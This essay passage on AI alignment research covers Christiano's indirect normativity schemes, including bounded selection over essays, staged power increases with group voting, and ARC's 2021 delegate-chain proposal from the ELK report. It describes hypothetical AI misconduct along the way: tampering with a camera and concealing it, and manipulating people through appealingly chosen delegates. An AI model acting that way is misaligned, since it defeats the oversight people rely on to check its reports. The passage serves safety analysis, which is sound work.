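The deliberator therefore has to limit how much selection it does in total. If one ordinary essay in 2^40 is harmful and it wants to keep the total risk below 1%, its programs can draw about 11 billion essays altogether. It could make 10,000 queries that each choose the best of 1.1 million essays, or ten million queries that each choose the best of 1,100.

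These calculations may be too pessimistic. The total risk could be much lower if the queries aren't independent because the same few essays keep coming up. One harmful message might also fail to change the final answer if other people notice the problem. But messages that are harmless separately might be harmful in sequence. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to a series of decisions and shows how to calculate the best policy efficiently, but it relies on the assumption that costs are independent, which a carefully arranged series of messages could violate.

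*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a more general version of the deliberator's problem. Its example is Emmy, an agent who is part of the world she reasons about and has to avoid creating intelligent subsystems as she thinks, or keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with her goals. A deliberator would still face this problem, and one with a hypercomputer could create far more dangerous subsystems than we can. An early critic compared the whole approach to fighting global warming by building a city on the Moon for people to work on global warming, and thought we might as well try to solve the problem here and now.

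The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the deliberator takes no resources to build and could have much longer to think. But it still seems wrong to assume that the deliberator will solve a safety problem just because it can notice the problem.

### Increasing power in stages

The designer could instead start with strict limits and let the deliberator relax them gradually. Each increase in power would need approval from people who had deliberated with the existing amount. It might work like this:

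1. The deliberator starts with a text editor, ordinary arithmetic and a few copies of itself. It decides which programs would be safe to run next.
2. It gets a proof checker and programs with short time limits, and uses them to study how a search could mislead it.
3. It can read the best of 1,000 ordinary essays, then the best of a million, with a limit on the total.
4. Later groups decide whether to allow simulations of other people, larger searches and eventually programs of any length.

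This would let Christiano's deliberator eventually run programs that need arbitrarily large amounts of computation, but only after it had thought about how to do so safely. A participant in the 2012 discussion similarly suggested that the outer AI needs operating principles that are good enough to start with but allow fundamental correction as the deliberation proceeds.

The main weakness is that a harmful message at one stage could corrupt the decision about the next. To reduce this risk, several groups could work separately and vote on each increase. If each of three groups has an independent 1% chance of reading something harmful, the chance that at least two are compromised, enough to approve an increase by majority vote, is about 0.03%. If all three must agree, the chance that compromised groups could approve an increase by themselves falls to one in a million, but a single compromised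 group could block every increase.

Copies of one person all have the same weaknesses, but groups of them can still be independent if each group draws its own random essays, since they would rarely encounter the same harmful one. If each group instead searched for the most convincing essay of all, they would all read the same essay and probably make the same mistake. Voting therefore works much better with limited selection than with unlimited search.

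Another safeguard would be to save a copy of the deliberator before each stage and ask it to judge the results. The copy wouldn't have read any of the new messages, but it might reject a real discovery because it hadn't followed the reasoning. The designer has to decide how much the copy should read, since reading more makes it less useful as an independent check.

### The 2021 version

In 2021 Christiano returned to indirect normativity in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. The report is mainly about getting an AI to reveal what it knows. For example, an AI might predict that a camera will show happy people because somebody has tampered with the camera. The problem is how to train it to report the tampering.

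One section of the report assumes that researchers have solved this and can get truthful answers to clear questions about the consequences of an AI's actions. The AI still couldn't just ask people whether the distant future will be good, because people today may lack the concepts they need to judge it. *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, an online discussion, quotes the proposed solution, which goes roughly like this:

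1. You judge what happens to you over the next 24 hours, and whom you would trust to make later decisions. By default this is yourself in the near future, but you could choose someone wiser.
2. You pick your favorite among the possible delegates that the AI is considering.
3. Your delegate picks another delegate, who picks another, and so on.
4. After many steps, the delegates understand enough to judge the distant future, and the AI uses their judgments to choose what to do now.

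Christiano wanted these people to be as similar as possible to the people who will actually exist, ideally so similar that nobody would suspect they were there to define the AI's goal. The AI would mostly need to answer questions about how people behave and what will happen in the world, which it should be good at.

The delegates also don't have to rate their own world. They say what they want to happen, and the AI predicts whether it could achieve that. If it predicts that it couldn't, because it would have gathered too few resources, it chooses a different course of action now. This separation is meant to avoid giving the AI a reason to manipulate people into being pleased with their situation.

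The new version lacks the mathematical precision of the 2012 construction. It needs a solution to an unsolved problem, and an AI that can keep people safe while they work out what they want. The delegates also don't start with an infinite computer that can answer any question, so their thinking depends on what they and their AI can do in the real world. A critic worried that the chain might eventually reach people in a world that the AI considers very unlikely and has little reason to understand.

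The risk of manipulation doesn't disappear either. In step 2, you choose your favorite of the delegates the AI offers. If the AI considers an enormous number of futures, the most appealing delegate could resemble a marketing world, in that they seem wise in every way you know how to check. Truthful answers would help if you asked about something specific, such as a secret bribe, but "Is this person really wiser than me?" is not a clear question. Staying close to the default delegate, which is yourself tomorrow, makes this kind of selection much weaker.

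Small risks could still build up. If you delegated to yourself every day for a century, there would be about 36,500 steps. With a one in a million chance of a serious mistake at each step, the chance of at least one would be about 3.6%, and with a one in 10,000 chance it would be about 97%.

Christiano pointed out another problem he didn't know how to solve. Later delegates may realize that something went badly wrong in their past, but reporting it could cause the AI to choose a different future where they never exist, so they might claim to be satisfied. If people look for signs that a possible future is their own and prefer it for that reason, the AI may also lose its incentive to gather resources that could help them. He thought restoring this incentive would mean giving up the separation that was supposed to discourage manipulation.

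The delegates could still decide to use predictions about hypothetical people, which would bring back many of the dangers of the 2012 version, but they would choose when to do it. In a reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, ARC hopes that AI will give people time, space and safety to work out what they want, while keeping their options open. If AI becomes part of that process, people should decide when and how, without having to accept whatever a competitive race does to their values.
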